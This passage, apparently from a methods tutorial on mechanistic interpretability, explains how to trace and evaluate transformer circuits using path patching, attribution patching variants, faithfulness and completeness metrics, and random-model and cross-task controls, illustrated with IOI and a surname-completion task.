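Wang and colleagues did not search for heads that affect the name movers' values, because the name movers seemed simply to copy names. They also skipped the keys, reasoning that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task. Both arguments were reasonable for IOI, but on a new task the researcher should test the queries, keys and values. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks* tested all three on prompts like "The capital of France is" and found that the mover heads depended mostly on their values at the country's name, and that those values depended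 on early MLP blocks.

The counterfactual prompt has to suit the stage of the tracing. For the surname task, changing the last name should reveal the heads that affect the output, but finding what feeds the induction heads' keys requires the prompt with the first names swapped.

An omission at one stage also carries over to the next. If the researcher overlooks a head near the output, they will not search for the heads that act only through it.

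### What recomputed MLP blocks can hide

In pass 3, researchers usually hold the other attention heads fixed but let the MLP blocks recompute. A "direct" effect of head 2.2 on head 5.5 may therefore pass through the MLP blocks in layers 2, 3 and 4, any of which may transform the signal. Wang and colleagues focused on attention heads because only heads move information between positions, which IOI requires.

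This choice left out a lot for IOI. Ablating the first MLP block alone reversed the sign of the logit difference.

A simple remedy is to repeat pass 3 with the MLP blocks also held fixed. The difference from the first result estimates how much of the effect goes through them. The researcher can also treat the blocks as senders and receivers. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks* did this for greater-than in GPT-2 medium and found that MLP blocks had the largest direct effects on the output, so a search restricted to heads would have missed the main part of that circuit.

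### Estimating many effects at once

Exact patching becomes expensive when there are many components or connections. Attribution patching is then the cheaper option. Written out, its estimate is:

estimated effect of a component = (a′ − a) · g

Here a is the component's output on the original prompt, a′ is its output on the counterfactual, and g is the gradient of the score with respect to the component's output, computed on the original prompt. The dot means multiplying matching entries and summing the products over all token positions. If a = (1, 2), a′ = (0, 4) and g = (0.5, −0.2), the estimate is −0.5 − 0.4 = −0.9, so inserting the counterfactual output should lower the logit difference by about 0.9.

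Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to the connection from component u to component v:

EAP(u → v) = (z′ − z) · ∂M(x)/∂i

where z and z′ are u's outputs on the original and counterfactual prompts, x is the original prompt's embeddings, M is the score and i is the input that v reads. Using the gradient at v's input restricts the estimate to u's influence through v.

The gradient on the original prompt can be misleading when the score is locally flat there. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore averaged it over several blends of the two prompts:

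EAP-IG(u → v) = (z′ − z) · (1/K) × Σ ∂M(x′ + (k/K)(x − x′))/∂i

Here x′ is the counterfactual's embeddings, K is the number of blends, and the sum runs over k from 1 to K. IG stands for integrated gradients. Hanna and colleagues found that K = 5 was enough. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, although scores from exact patching sometimes gave better circuits than either method.

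Two programs can both run EAP-IG with five steps and still compute different things. In the formula above, the last blend is the original prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) instead runs k from 0 to K − 1, which includes the counterfactual prompt and leaves out the original. With so few steps, this difference could change the ranking of components with similar scores.

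The table compares the compute needed for one prompt pair in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks and, by Hanna and colleagues' count, 32,491 edges.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of every head and MLP block | 158 | 0 |
| Exact patching of every edge | 32,493 | 0 |
| EAP, all edges | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG with five steps, all edges | 6 | 5 |

For whole components in a small model, exact patching takes so little compute that there is little reason to estimate its results with gradient methods. Those methods become worthwhile for edges, neurons or large models. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP and EAP-IG both still need an aligned counterfactual, so they don't make the prompts any easier to write.

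### Where the estimates go wrong

Gradient estimates can be badly wrong for large patches to attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and one token's match score is 7 higher than the other's. The head gives the higher-scoring token 99.9% of its attention. A patch that swaps the scores would move nearly all the attention to the other token, but the gradient estimate is a shift of only 1.3 percentage points, about 80 times too small.

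*AtP* (2024) identifies this as one of two common reasons why attribution patching overlooks important components. When patching queries or keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. The other reason is cancellation. If a component's true effects along two routes are +1.2 and −0.7, its total effect is +0.5, but modest errors could turn the two estimates into +1.0 and −1.0, which sum to zero. To reduce this problem, *AtP* randomly drops parts of the gradient calculation so that the two effects don't always cancel.

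Plain EAP fails completely when the metric is KL divergence. The divergence between the original run and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and every edge gets a score of zero. EAP-IG avoids the problem because it computes most of its gradients on blended prompts.

A gradient taken on the original prompt estimates the effect of noising, so it can miss components in an OR arrangement, where a small change to either one makes no difference. If the gradient is taken on the counterfactual prompt, it estimates the effect of denoising and can instead miss components in an AND arrangement.

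Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, offer a way to tell which estimates to distrust. They write the error as

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

where δ is the change in the component's output, a′ − a, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to that output. The first term measures how much the response curves in the direction of the patch. Dividing its size by the size of the estimate gives a reliability score. Near 0, the estimate is probably sound. Near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. If the estimate is −1.0 and the curvature term is +0.8, the reliability score is 0.8 and the corrected effect is only −0.2.

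Most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network rather than the component itself. When Zhang and Wang corrected the estimates using only the curvature of each neuron's own activation function, the average error exceeded 750%, which was worse than making no correction. Their method computes the full curvature term without constructing H, but it takes about three times as much computation as a backward pass. That is too much to run on every component of a large model, so they use it only on components with poor reliability scores.

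Whichever estimate the researcher uses, they should also run exact patching on the top-ranked components, including many more than they expect to keep. For a circuit of about 15 heads, testing the top 40 is reasonable. The report should give the estimated and exact values for each head. If the signs differ or the ranking changes a lot, the estimates are unreliable for this task.

Checking the top of the list catches only heads that the estimate overrated. To look for heads it underrated, *AtP* sets the highly ranked components aside and patches random groups of the rest. If many groups barely change the score, the remaining components are unlikely to include one with a large effect. Effects within a group can also cancel out, so the researcher should test many different groups.

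### Relevance patching

*RelP* (2025) keeps the speed of attribution patching but changes how the gradient is calculated on the backward pass, without changing the model's output. It treats certain quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the scale in each normalisation layer, and replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. This avoids many of the flat spots where an ordinary gradient is misleading.

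*RelP* compared its scores with those from exact patching on 100 IOI prompts in each of eight models, from Pythia 70M to Qwen2 7B. Its scores matched exact patching more closely than attribution patching's scores did, particularly for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

The version that Li and Subramani describe holds the attention weights constant, as circuit-tracer does, so it doesn't measure a head's effect on where a later head attends. It could therefore underrate the S-inhibition heads. EAP-IG lets gradients pass through the attention weights, which may be one reason the two methods often rank components differently. On a task that might involve steering attention, exact path patching into the queries is a better test than either.

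### Deciding how large the circuit is

All these methods give every component a score, and the researcher has to choose a cutoff. One option is to keep every component whose effect exceeds a threshold, such as 2% of the logit difference, and another is to keep a fixed number of the top-scoring components. For its comparison of circuits, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks* kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of the search, or about eight of GPT-2 medium's 384 heads per stage, however weak their effects. Wang and colleagues also used 2% for backup heads, but as a threshold on effect size, which could have kept none or dozens.

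The ranking should use absolute values, so that it keeps components that hurt performance, such as the negative name movers.

Taking the top n edges can also leave components in the circuit with no incoming or no outgoing edges. A component with no incoming edges gets all of its inputs from the counterfactual run, so it contributes nothing. Hanna and colleagues therefore removed both kinds of component. They also chose edges with a greedy search, because it gave more faithful circuits than taking the top n.

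No single cut-off is right, so the report should show what happens across a range. Hanna and colleagues built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, and went up to 2,000 if none of these was faithful. They were looking for a circuit with 1–2% of the model's edges that recovered at least 85% of its performance. An invented sweep for the surname task might look like this:

| Smallest effect kept | Heads in the circuit | Behaviour recovered |
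|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 55% |
| 5% | 7 | 78% |
| 2% | 15 | 86% |
| 1% | 31 | 88% |

Going from 7 heads to 15 adds 8 percentage points, and doubling the circuit again adds only 2. The report should list which heads enter at each row and mark the cut-off chosen in advance, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on that cut-off. If one of the two predicted induction heads enters only at 1%, the evidence for including it in the circuit is weak.

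A researcher who finds a separate circuit for each prompt needs a second cut-off for how often a component must recur across prompts to count as part of the task's circuit. Li and Subramani scored heads and MLP blocks with EAP-IG and kept the top 10% on each prompt. Components that appeared on at least 85% of a task's prompts made up 61% of a typical prompt's circuit, but those that appeared on every prompt made up only 39%. For single neurons, almost none of the circuit was shared at the 85% cut-off. Depending on the cut-off, the same data could support a claim that the task has a stable circuit or that it has none, so this cut-off also belongs in the sweep.

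### When another head takes over

Backup heads are the best-known OR arrangement in a real model. To find the ones that compensate for the three name movers in IOI, Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers and reran path patching to the output. Several heads that had slight effects before the ablation were now the main contributors. The two negative name movers did less harm, and one of them, 10.7, now helped.

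Of the eight backup heads that replaced the name movers, four attended and copied in much the same way as the originals. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, and the other two mostly attended to the repeated name. A search for heads that behave like a known head could therefore miss half of its backups.

Compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study by McGrath and colleagues in which later components compensated for about 70% of what an ablated one had contributed. At that rate, a head that adds 1.0 to the logit difference would seem to add only 0.3. This could lower its rank but usually wouldn't hide it. The drop of only 5% after ablating the name movers is an extreme case.

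Path patching to the output avoids the problem because it holds the other heads fixed, so they can't compensate. To test for compensation, the researcher measures a head's direct effect with path patching and its total effect with ordinary ablation. If the direct effect is −1.0 and the total is −0.3, later components have compensated for 0.7. The researcher then ablates the head and repeats path patching for the later components. If their contributions have risen by about 0.7 in total, they are backups. If none has changed, backup heads don't explain the gap, and the researcher should look for an error in one of the measurements.

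Backup heads belong in an account of what the model can do when damaged, but an account of what it normally does could leave them out, as long as the omission is stated.

### Naming what a component does

Patching shows that a head matters but not what it does. A label such as "induction head" needs further evidence, and researchers usually start with attention patterns because they are easy to inspect. The patterns show where a head reads from, but the head may not pass on anything useful from there.

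*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks* reports that three heads at the end of the Colored Objects prompt attended mostly to the name of the object in question and to the word "color". Blocking their attention to the object's name reduced accuracy from about 50% to 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three colours. Blocking their attention to "color" did not reduce accuracy. The attention pattern alone would have suggested that both words were equally important. The word "color" may still matter, because the model could have used other parts of the prompt to determine that it should name a colour.

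The researcher should also examine the head's output. For a head that acts on the model's output, this means multiplying the head's output by the vector that produces each candidate answer's logit. Wang and colleagues did this for the name movers on 500 sentences and found that the more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. The same test distinguishes name movers from negative name movers, which have similar attention patterns.

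The most convincing evidence for a head's proposed role is an intervention whose result that role predicts in advance. If the three heads in Colored Objects carry information about which object the question is about, then blocking that information should make the model pick among the three colours at random. Accuracy after blocking was 35%, close to the one in three this predicts. As a control, blocking the same attention in three randomly chosen heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

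The prediction can also be about another component. The S-inhibition heads supposedly steer the name movers away from the repeated name. If so, patching the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers' queries should move attention back towards that name, and it did. Wang and colleagues also suspected that these heads signal where the first "John" is relative to the second, not its absolute position in the sentence. They patched in the heads' outputs from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two mentions. The logit difference hardly changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, as expected from their explanation.

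A head's familiar label does not establish what it does in a new circuit, but testing the head on other inputs shows how far the label applies. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens, but the IOI circuit uses their output mainly as a pointer. Conversely, head 0.10 attends to repeated names but did not stand out as a duplicate token head on random tokens.

For the surname task, suppose that head 5.5 attends from the last "Mary" to "Stone" and raises the score of "Stone". It could be copying whatever followed "Mary" earlier, or it could be attending specifically to surnames. Replacing "Stone" with "table" would distinguish these explanations, because only a general copying head should still attend to the replacement and raise its score.

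## Scoring the circuit and ruling out false findings

By this stage the researcher has a list of components and an explanation of what each one does. Scoring the circuit tests whether these components can do the task with the rest of the model ablated. Negative controls test whether the same methods would produce an equally convincing circuit where none exists.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

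Wang and colleagues judged the IOI circuit by three criteria. A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole model, complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing else.

To measure faithfulness, they ran the circuit with all the other heads ablated and compared its average logit difference, F(C), with the whole model's, F(M). F(C) was 0.46 below F(M), which was 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance.

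Many later studies use a normalised score like CircuitKIT's, with the fully ablated model's score as the baseline.

Suppose the whole model scores +3 on the surname task, ablating everything with counterfactual values gives −3, and the 15-head circuit scores +2.16. The circuit's faithfulness is (2.16 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 86%. Without subtracting the −3 baseline, it would be 2.16 / 3 = 72%. Percentages from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same formula.

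A score above 1 means the circuit does the task better than the model. If the surname circuit left out a head that lowers the score of "Stone", its logit difference might rise to +3.6 and its faithfulness to 1.1. This counts against the circuit, because it should reproduce everything the model does on the task, including what makes the model perform worse. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits of features for reading ambiguous sentences, including one in the small model Pythia-70M that scored 3.48 and one in a Gemma model that scored 0.07. Lowering the threshold to let in more features moved faithfulness towards 1, but slowly and unevenly.

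Even an average score of exactly 1 can mislead. A circuit that scores 1.6 on half of the prompts and 0.4 on the other half averages 1 without matching the model on any prompt. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) therefore looked for the prompts on which the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits differed most from the whole model. The IOI and docstring circuits failed to match the model even on some ordinary prompts from the original tasks.

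A faithful circuit can also leave out backups. In an OR arrangement, a circuit containing only one of the two components is perfectly faithful. To test for completeness, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the model, and checked whether the two still scored alike:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

In the OR example, K is the one component in the circuit. Removing K breaks the circuit, but the model still works through the other component, so the gap is large.

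A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and a greedy search that built K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The random subsets and the classes gave small gaps, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is most of the model's score, so the circuit is missing something. It isn't obvious what, because the sets found by the greedy search mixed heads from several classes and mostly had no clear interpretation.

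For minimality, each head in the circuit needs some set K for which removing the head as well makes a difference:

minimality score = |F(C without K and the head) − F(C without K)|

The test removes K first because a head with a backup can look useless while the backup is still in place. Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's score. This is a lenient test, since 1% is only 0.036 and Wang and colleagues could choose a different K for each head.

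"Interpretability in the Wild" also scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so faithfulness alone would have favored it. Knocking out random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete, although greedy search found similarly large completeness gaps in both circuits.

The formal definitions don't always match the ideas behind them. Niels and Iván point out in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that removing components can make an incomplete circuit complete. Suppose three heads add +3, −1 and +1 to the logit difference, so the model scores 3. A circuit of the first two heads scores 2 and fails the completeness test. Without the −1 head, the circuit scores 3. It also passes the completeness test, because removing its only head takes both the circuit and the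 model to zero. The smaller circuit scores better even though it omits two active heads instead of one. The test doesn't detect the omitted heads because it only removes heads in the circuit.

### How the ablation changes the score

All of these scores depend on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices:

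- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or whole paths
- which replacement values to use
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to remove the original prompt's information or restore it
- whether to patch the circuit or everything outside it

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two had made the same six choices. Small, reasonable-looking changes to these choices often gave very different faithfulness scores on published circuits, including those for IOI and docstrings.

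The replacement values determine how much of the task the circuit has to perform. Zeros remove everything a component contributes. Averages and counterfactual values remove only what varies between prompts. They leave in place the information the prompts share, such as that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to choose which name. An average also depends on how many prompts are used to compute it.

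A post about the paper *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* concludes that the correct circuit for a set of prompts is undefined, because the ablation helps to define the task. A reader replied that a clear enough question has one correct ablation. For example, someone who wants to know how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch should use zeros. Both points seem right. A researcher with a precise question can choose an ablation to fit it, but two circuits found with different ablations may be answers to different questions, so a mismatch between them isn't necessarily a failed replication.

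The choice between components and connections matters because most components have several connections. Suppose a circuit includes the connections A→B and D→C but not A→C. If the researcher keeps all four components intact, A can still influence C, but ablating the A→C connection prevents this. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as heads joined by particular connections, but they measured its faithfulness by keeping whole heads intact. According to the post, the IOI and docstring circuits are much less faithful than reported when tested more precisely.

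The last two choices on the list combine into four tests:

| Prompt the model runs on | What the researcher patches | Where the values come from | What should happen if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The circuit | Counterfactual | The model fails |
| Counterfactual | The circuit | Original | The right answer returns |
| Original | Everything else | Counterfactual | The model still succeeds |
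| Counterfactual | Everything else | Original | The model still gives the counterfactual answer |

Ablating everything outside the circuit in an original run tests whether the circuit is enough on its own. Restoring the circuit in a counterfactual run is a less strict test, because the restored signals can also travel through components outside the circuit, and the score may then include their effects. The docstring study restored the circuit, which may be one reason its circuit did worse in later tests.

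A score can also depend on whether you average across prompts before or after comparing the circuit with the model. Suppose the whole model scores 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit scores 4 and 0. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.5 = 80%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages gives 50%, because the prompt on which the model scores low then counts as much as the other. Wang and colleagues averaged before comparing, which is safer when the model's score on some prompts is close to zero.

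### Statistical tests of six circuits

A faithfulness score has no natural pass mark. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) proposed statistical tests that do, and applied them to four circuits from trained models (IOI, greater-than, docstring and induction) and two built with Tracr. Each of the three strictest tests has the null hypothesis that the circuit is ideal in some respect, and the circuit passes if the test doesn't reject that hypothesis.

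| Test | Null hypothesis | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | On a random prompt, the circuit is about as likely to outscore the model as the model is to outscore the circuit | Both Tracr circuits |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the rest of the model's scores are unrelated to the whole model's scores | Both Tracr circuits, induction |
| Minimality | Removing a connection from the circuit changes the score more than removing an irrelevant one usually does | Both Tracr circuits, induction, docstring |

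The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the full model but ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that recovered 97% of the model's score on every prompt would therefore fail because it always scored lower, while one that scored far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass.

The minimality test needs examples of irrelevant connections, but nobody knows in advance which ones those are. Shi and colleagues therefore added random paths to the circuit and assumed that these were irrelevant. They compared how much the score changed when they removed a connection from an added path with how much it changed when they removed one of the circuit's own connections. They also corrected for the number of tests. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% across 1,000 connections, each test needs a significance level of 0.005%.

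The IOI circuit failed this test even though every head had passed Wang and colleagues' version, which is possible because a useful head can have some connections that aren't useful. Shi and colleagues could remove 20% of the connections from two of the circuits with little effect on how well those circuits approximated the model.

Passing a test means only that it found no evidence against the circuit, so a test with few prompts is easier to pass. Circuits that capture much of the mechanism also often fail. The IOI and greater-than circuits, for example, fail all three tests. The tests are most useful for finding where a circuit falls short.

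### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Researchers often use faithfulness to choose between candidate circuits, and search algorithms use it to select which connections to keep. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the better circuit gets the better faithfulness score in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026).

They started from 14 reference circuits. Four came from published analyses: IOI (963 connections), greater-than (235), docstring (24), and a circuit of eight heads for completing acronyms. The other ten came from InterpBench. The size of a reference circuit depends on which connections are counted. One InterpBench circuit has 30 connections as listed, but 587 when every connection leaving its components is included, which is how the benchmark's software runs it.

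Geng and colleagues made alternatives to each reference circuit by swapping part of it for randomly chosen parts of the model outside it, keeping the circuit's size the same. The swaps ranged from a single component or connection to 75% of the circuit, with about 30 random versions at each swap size. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts using KL divergence. On another 100 held-out prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the whole model, including when the model was wrong. For the greater-than task, they instead checked whether the circuit gave a valid year. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score did worse on the held-out prompts.

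With replacement values from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits on the four published tasks, and 0.7% to 16.3% on InterpBench. Other replacement values often did worse. With zeros, faithfulness misranked 53.4% of the greater-than pairs, and in those pairs the circuit with the better faithfulness score did 25.5 percentage points worse on the held-out prompts. But when Geng and colleagues compared edited IOI circuits with the reference circuit, zeros did better than averages, with 3.9% of pairs misranked instead of 33.9%.

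The held-out test always used values from other prompts, so the high rates for zeros and averages partly show that different ablations give different results. Someone who thought zeros were the right ablation for their question wouldn't accept this test as decisive. The lower rates for values from other prompts are better evidence of a problem, because in that case the scoring and the held-out test used the same kind of ablation.

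Geng and colleagues then ran four search methods 30 times on each task: edge attribution patching, its version with integrated gradients, ACDC, and a method that learns which connections to keep. On the published tasks, ranking circuits by faithfulness put between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs found by the same method in the wrong order. Most of these mistakes were small, since the higher-ranked circuit was only one or two points worse on average. With 100 test prompts and three sets of replacement values for each, one point is three answers out of 300, so some of the mistakes might disappear with new prompts. But in 144 comparisons across the three kinds of ablation, a circuit that was at least five points worse scored better on KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference.

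Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, and some circuits tolerate the unfamiliar inputs better than others. To test this, they took 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. In 96 of the pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking on both sets. In 60, restoring about 5% of the available groups of signals was enough.

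This is good evidence that the replacement values influence which circuit ranks higher. It is weaker evidence that context distortion explains misranking in general, because the search had up to 50 attempts at each pair. Such a search might also reverse many correct rankings. The restored signals may also carry information that the circuit can't compute itself, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, so restoring them isn't a better way to score circuits.

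More fundamentally, two circuits can give the same answers by different mechanisms. The InterpBench results illustrate this because the intended circuits are known. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients found circuits of the same size as the intended ones. On average, these matched the model's answers more often than the intended circuit did on nine of the ten tasks, and equally often on the tenth. On one task they agreed with the model 99.8% of the time, compared with 97.3% for the intended circuit. Choosing the circuit that best matched the model on held-out inputs would often have meant rejecting the one that Gupta and colleagues built into the model.

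On the docstring task, by contrast, the published circuit gave the same answer as the model on only 34% of held-out prompts. This fits Conmy and colleagues' finding that their version of the circuit preferred the wrong variable name.

For the surname task, it would be sensible to score several candidate circuits on new prompts with at least two kinds of ablation, and to report all those that score about equally well. If only some of these include head 5.5, an intervention that tests what the head does, such as replacing "Stone" with "table", would be more informative than a slight difference in score.

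### Random circuits

A faithfulness of 0.86 means little if random circuits of the same size score 0.80. Shi and colleagues turned this comparison into a fourth test, sufficiency. Its null hypothesis is that the proportion of random circuits less faithful than the tested circuit is below a set threshold, such as 90%. The circuit passes this test if the researcher can reject the null hypothesis. The researcher can make the test harder by raising the threshold or by drawing the random circuits from a more demanding set. Shi and colleagues concluded that the four circuits from trained models were far from random, although they fell short of the ideal.

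The same control works when the researcher ablates the circuit instead of running it alone. Removing any 15 components does some damage, so the question is whether removing the circuit does more. Li and Subramani express this as

necessity = (accuracy without a random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

If a model gets 90% of prompts right normally, 70% without a random set and 15% without the circuit, necessity is (70 − 15) / 90 = 0.61.

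The random set should have the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks as the circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, MLP blocks are about 4% of the components but as much as 41% of a circuit. An MLP block usually has far more influence than a head, so ablating a random set made up mostly of heads would do less damage and make almost any circuit look important by comparison. Li and Subramani matched their random sets this way and drew them entirely from outside the circuit.

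A matched set isn't always available. In the two Gemma 2 models tested, over 90% of the components in the circuits from one search method were MLP blocks. Each model has only 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit with 20 of them leaves six from which to draw a matched set.

Comparing the circuit with one random set is also not enough, because that set may happen to include an important component or miss them all. A circuit no better than random would beat all of 100 random sets only about 1% of the time. Beating them all still shows only that the search did better than picking components at random.

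### Untrained and randomised models

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations, and found areas that seemed to respond. They had tested a very large number of locations without correcting for it, so some appeared active by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It cites studies in which several kinds of method, including circuit discovery, produced plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights.

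The corresponding control is to run the whole analysis on a model with the same architecture but random weights. Some common rules for detecting components would fail it. If the effects in a random network roughly followed a bell curve, Zhang and Nanda's threshold of two standard deviations would still select six or seven of 144 heads, however small their effects. A fixed threshold, such as 2% of the trained model's logit difference, would avoid this.

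For many circuit studies, full randomisation is too easy a test. A randomised GPT-2 small can't complete surnames, so its average logit difference would be close to zero on both the original and counterfactual prompts. CircuitKIT, for example, would mark the normalised score as invalid. A researcher can still run the control by using KL divergence to measure how well a circuit reproduces the random model's output. If circuits of the usual size match the random model about as well as they match the trained one, a good score is weak evidence about what the trained model has learned.

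*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests less drastic controls, such as resetting one block of the model to random weights or using a copy from partway through training. On the surname task, the researcher could reset layer 5 and repeat the search. If the tool still ranked head 5.5 highly and gave it the same label, those results would be due to something other than what the head had learned. A copy from early in training, before induction heads have formed, would be a good control for a claim about induction.

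Statistical corrections can remove findings that arise from testing many components, but they don't help when several explanations fit the model equally well. Neural networks often have more than one pathway that is enough to produce a behaviour, so two researchers looking for a sufficient circuit may find different ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the deeper problem and recommends more targeted interventions to tell the explanations apart. It calls the comparison with a random network "a low bar", which seems fair. Failing the comparison is a serious problem for a circuit, but a circuit that passes may still be only one of several that could explain the behaviour.

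### Circuits from unrelated tasks

Comparisons with random circuits and random models can't rule out the possibility that a component matters for the new task only because it matters for everything the model does. The control is to ablate an unrelated task's circuit and check whether this harms performance on the new task less than ablating the proposed circuit does.

Li and Subramani ran this control on six tasks: addition, evaluating logical expressions, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard school science questions. They used five models with roughly 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each task and model, they used either EAP-IG or RelP to find the top 10% of components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) on each of 1,000 prompts. The task's circuit consisted of the components that were in the top 10% on at least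 half of the prompts. They then zero-ablated the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. They repeated the experiment with individual MLP neurons as the components.

One of their measures, reuse, is the share of a typical prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Another is the specificity gap:

specificity gap = drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits

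If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 59 on average, the gap is only 1 point and the addition circuit is barely specific to addition.

| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse across prompts | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in points of accuracy | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

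Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were stable from prompt to prompt but hardly specific to their tasks. By contrast, ablating a task's own neurons did much more harm than ablating another task's, but few of those neurons recurred from one prompt to the next. On most tasks, ablating either kind of circuit did more damage than ablating a matched random set, so the random control alone would not have revealed the lack of specificity in the head and MLP circuits.

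Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into shared components and components unique to one task. Removing the shared components did the most harm on every task except addition. Removing the components unique to addition's circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on other tasks, so a specific circuit can exist at this level. For the other tasks, removing the components that seemed specific to a task did about as much harm elsewhere as on that task, or more.

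In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads attended mainly to the start-of-text token, which in many models receives attention that isn't needed elsewhere. The other two attended to the relevant words in each task. This suggests that the shared components have a general function, although nobody has yet established what the 14 MLP blocks do.

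The choice of ablation does not seem to explain these results. When Li and Subramani used averages instead of zeros, the specificity gaps for components were still small, at 1.6 and 6.9 points. Features from sparse autoencoders, tested in one Gemma model, behaved much like neurons. The study covers only fairly small models and short tasks with a definite answer, so larger models or longer tasks might give different results.

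### What overlap is worth as evidence

Researchers often say a circuit has replicated on a new task because many of the same components reappear. For example, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* reports a 78% overlap in heads between two tasks. Li and Subramani show why such a figure needs a baseline.

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. With EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an index of only 0.23. For two circuits of 100 components each, these values correspond to about 72 and 37 shared components.

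High overlap between IOI and a new task therefore doesn't show that they share an algorithm if the same method finds nearly as much overlap between IOI and addition. A second tool can also find mostly different components on the original task without refuting the published circuit, since two reasonable methods can differ that much.

Much of the sharing in this study involved MLP blocks, whereas the 78% overlap figure counts attention heads found with exact path patching. MLP blocks could be common to most tasks while attention heads are more selective. The component results don't separate MLP blocks from heads, so the 78% figure is open to doubt but not refuted.

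The metric may also have increased the sharing. Li and Subramani ranked components by their effect on the log probability of the right answer. This gives credit to components that help the model produce the right type of answer, such as the head in the earlier example, which makes any surname more likely. Several of their tasks have the same type of answer, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Ranking components by logit difference might have produced more specific circuits.

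The methods overlap little partly because they estimate different effects. In this study, EAP-IG estimated the effect of putting counterfactual activations into the original run (noising), while RelP estimated the effect of putting original activations into the counterfactual run (denoising). Noising and denoising find different components in AND and OR arrangements. RelP also holds attention weights constant. The disagreement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that either method is wrong.

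Finally, sharing may be real and interesting. Li and Subramani raise the possibility that models learn general operations, such as retrieving an earlier word, and reuse them in many tasks. If so, we should not expect a circuit to be specific to one task. But claiming that two tasks share a retrieval operation is stronger than claiming that they share components, and it requires testing what the components do in each task.

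For the surname task, the researcher could report the overlap in heads next to three baselines, as in this invented example:

| Circuits compared | Jaccard index, heads only |
|---|---|
| Surname task and IOI | 0.45 |
| Surname task and greater-than, same method | 0.10 |
| Surname task, exact path patching and EAP-IG | 0.50 |
| Surname task, two separate samples of prompts | 0.80 |

These numbers would support a connection with IOI, because the overlap with IOI is far higher than the overlap with an unrelated task. It is also close to the agreement between two methods on the same task, which is about as high as one could expect. If the overlap with greater-than were 0.40 instead, the overlap with IOI would be almost no evidence of a connection.

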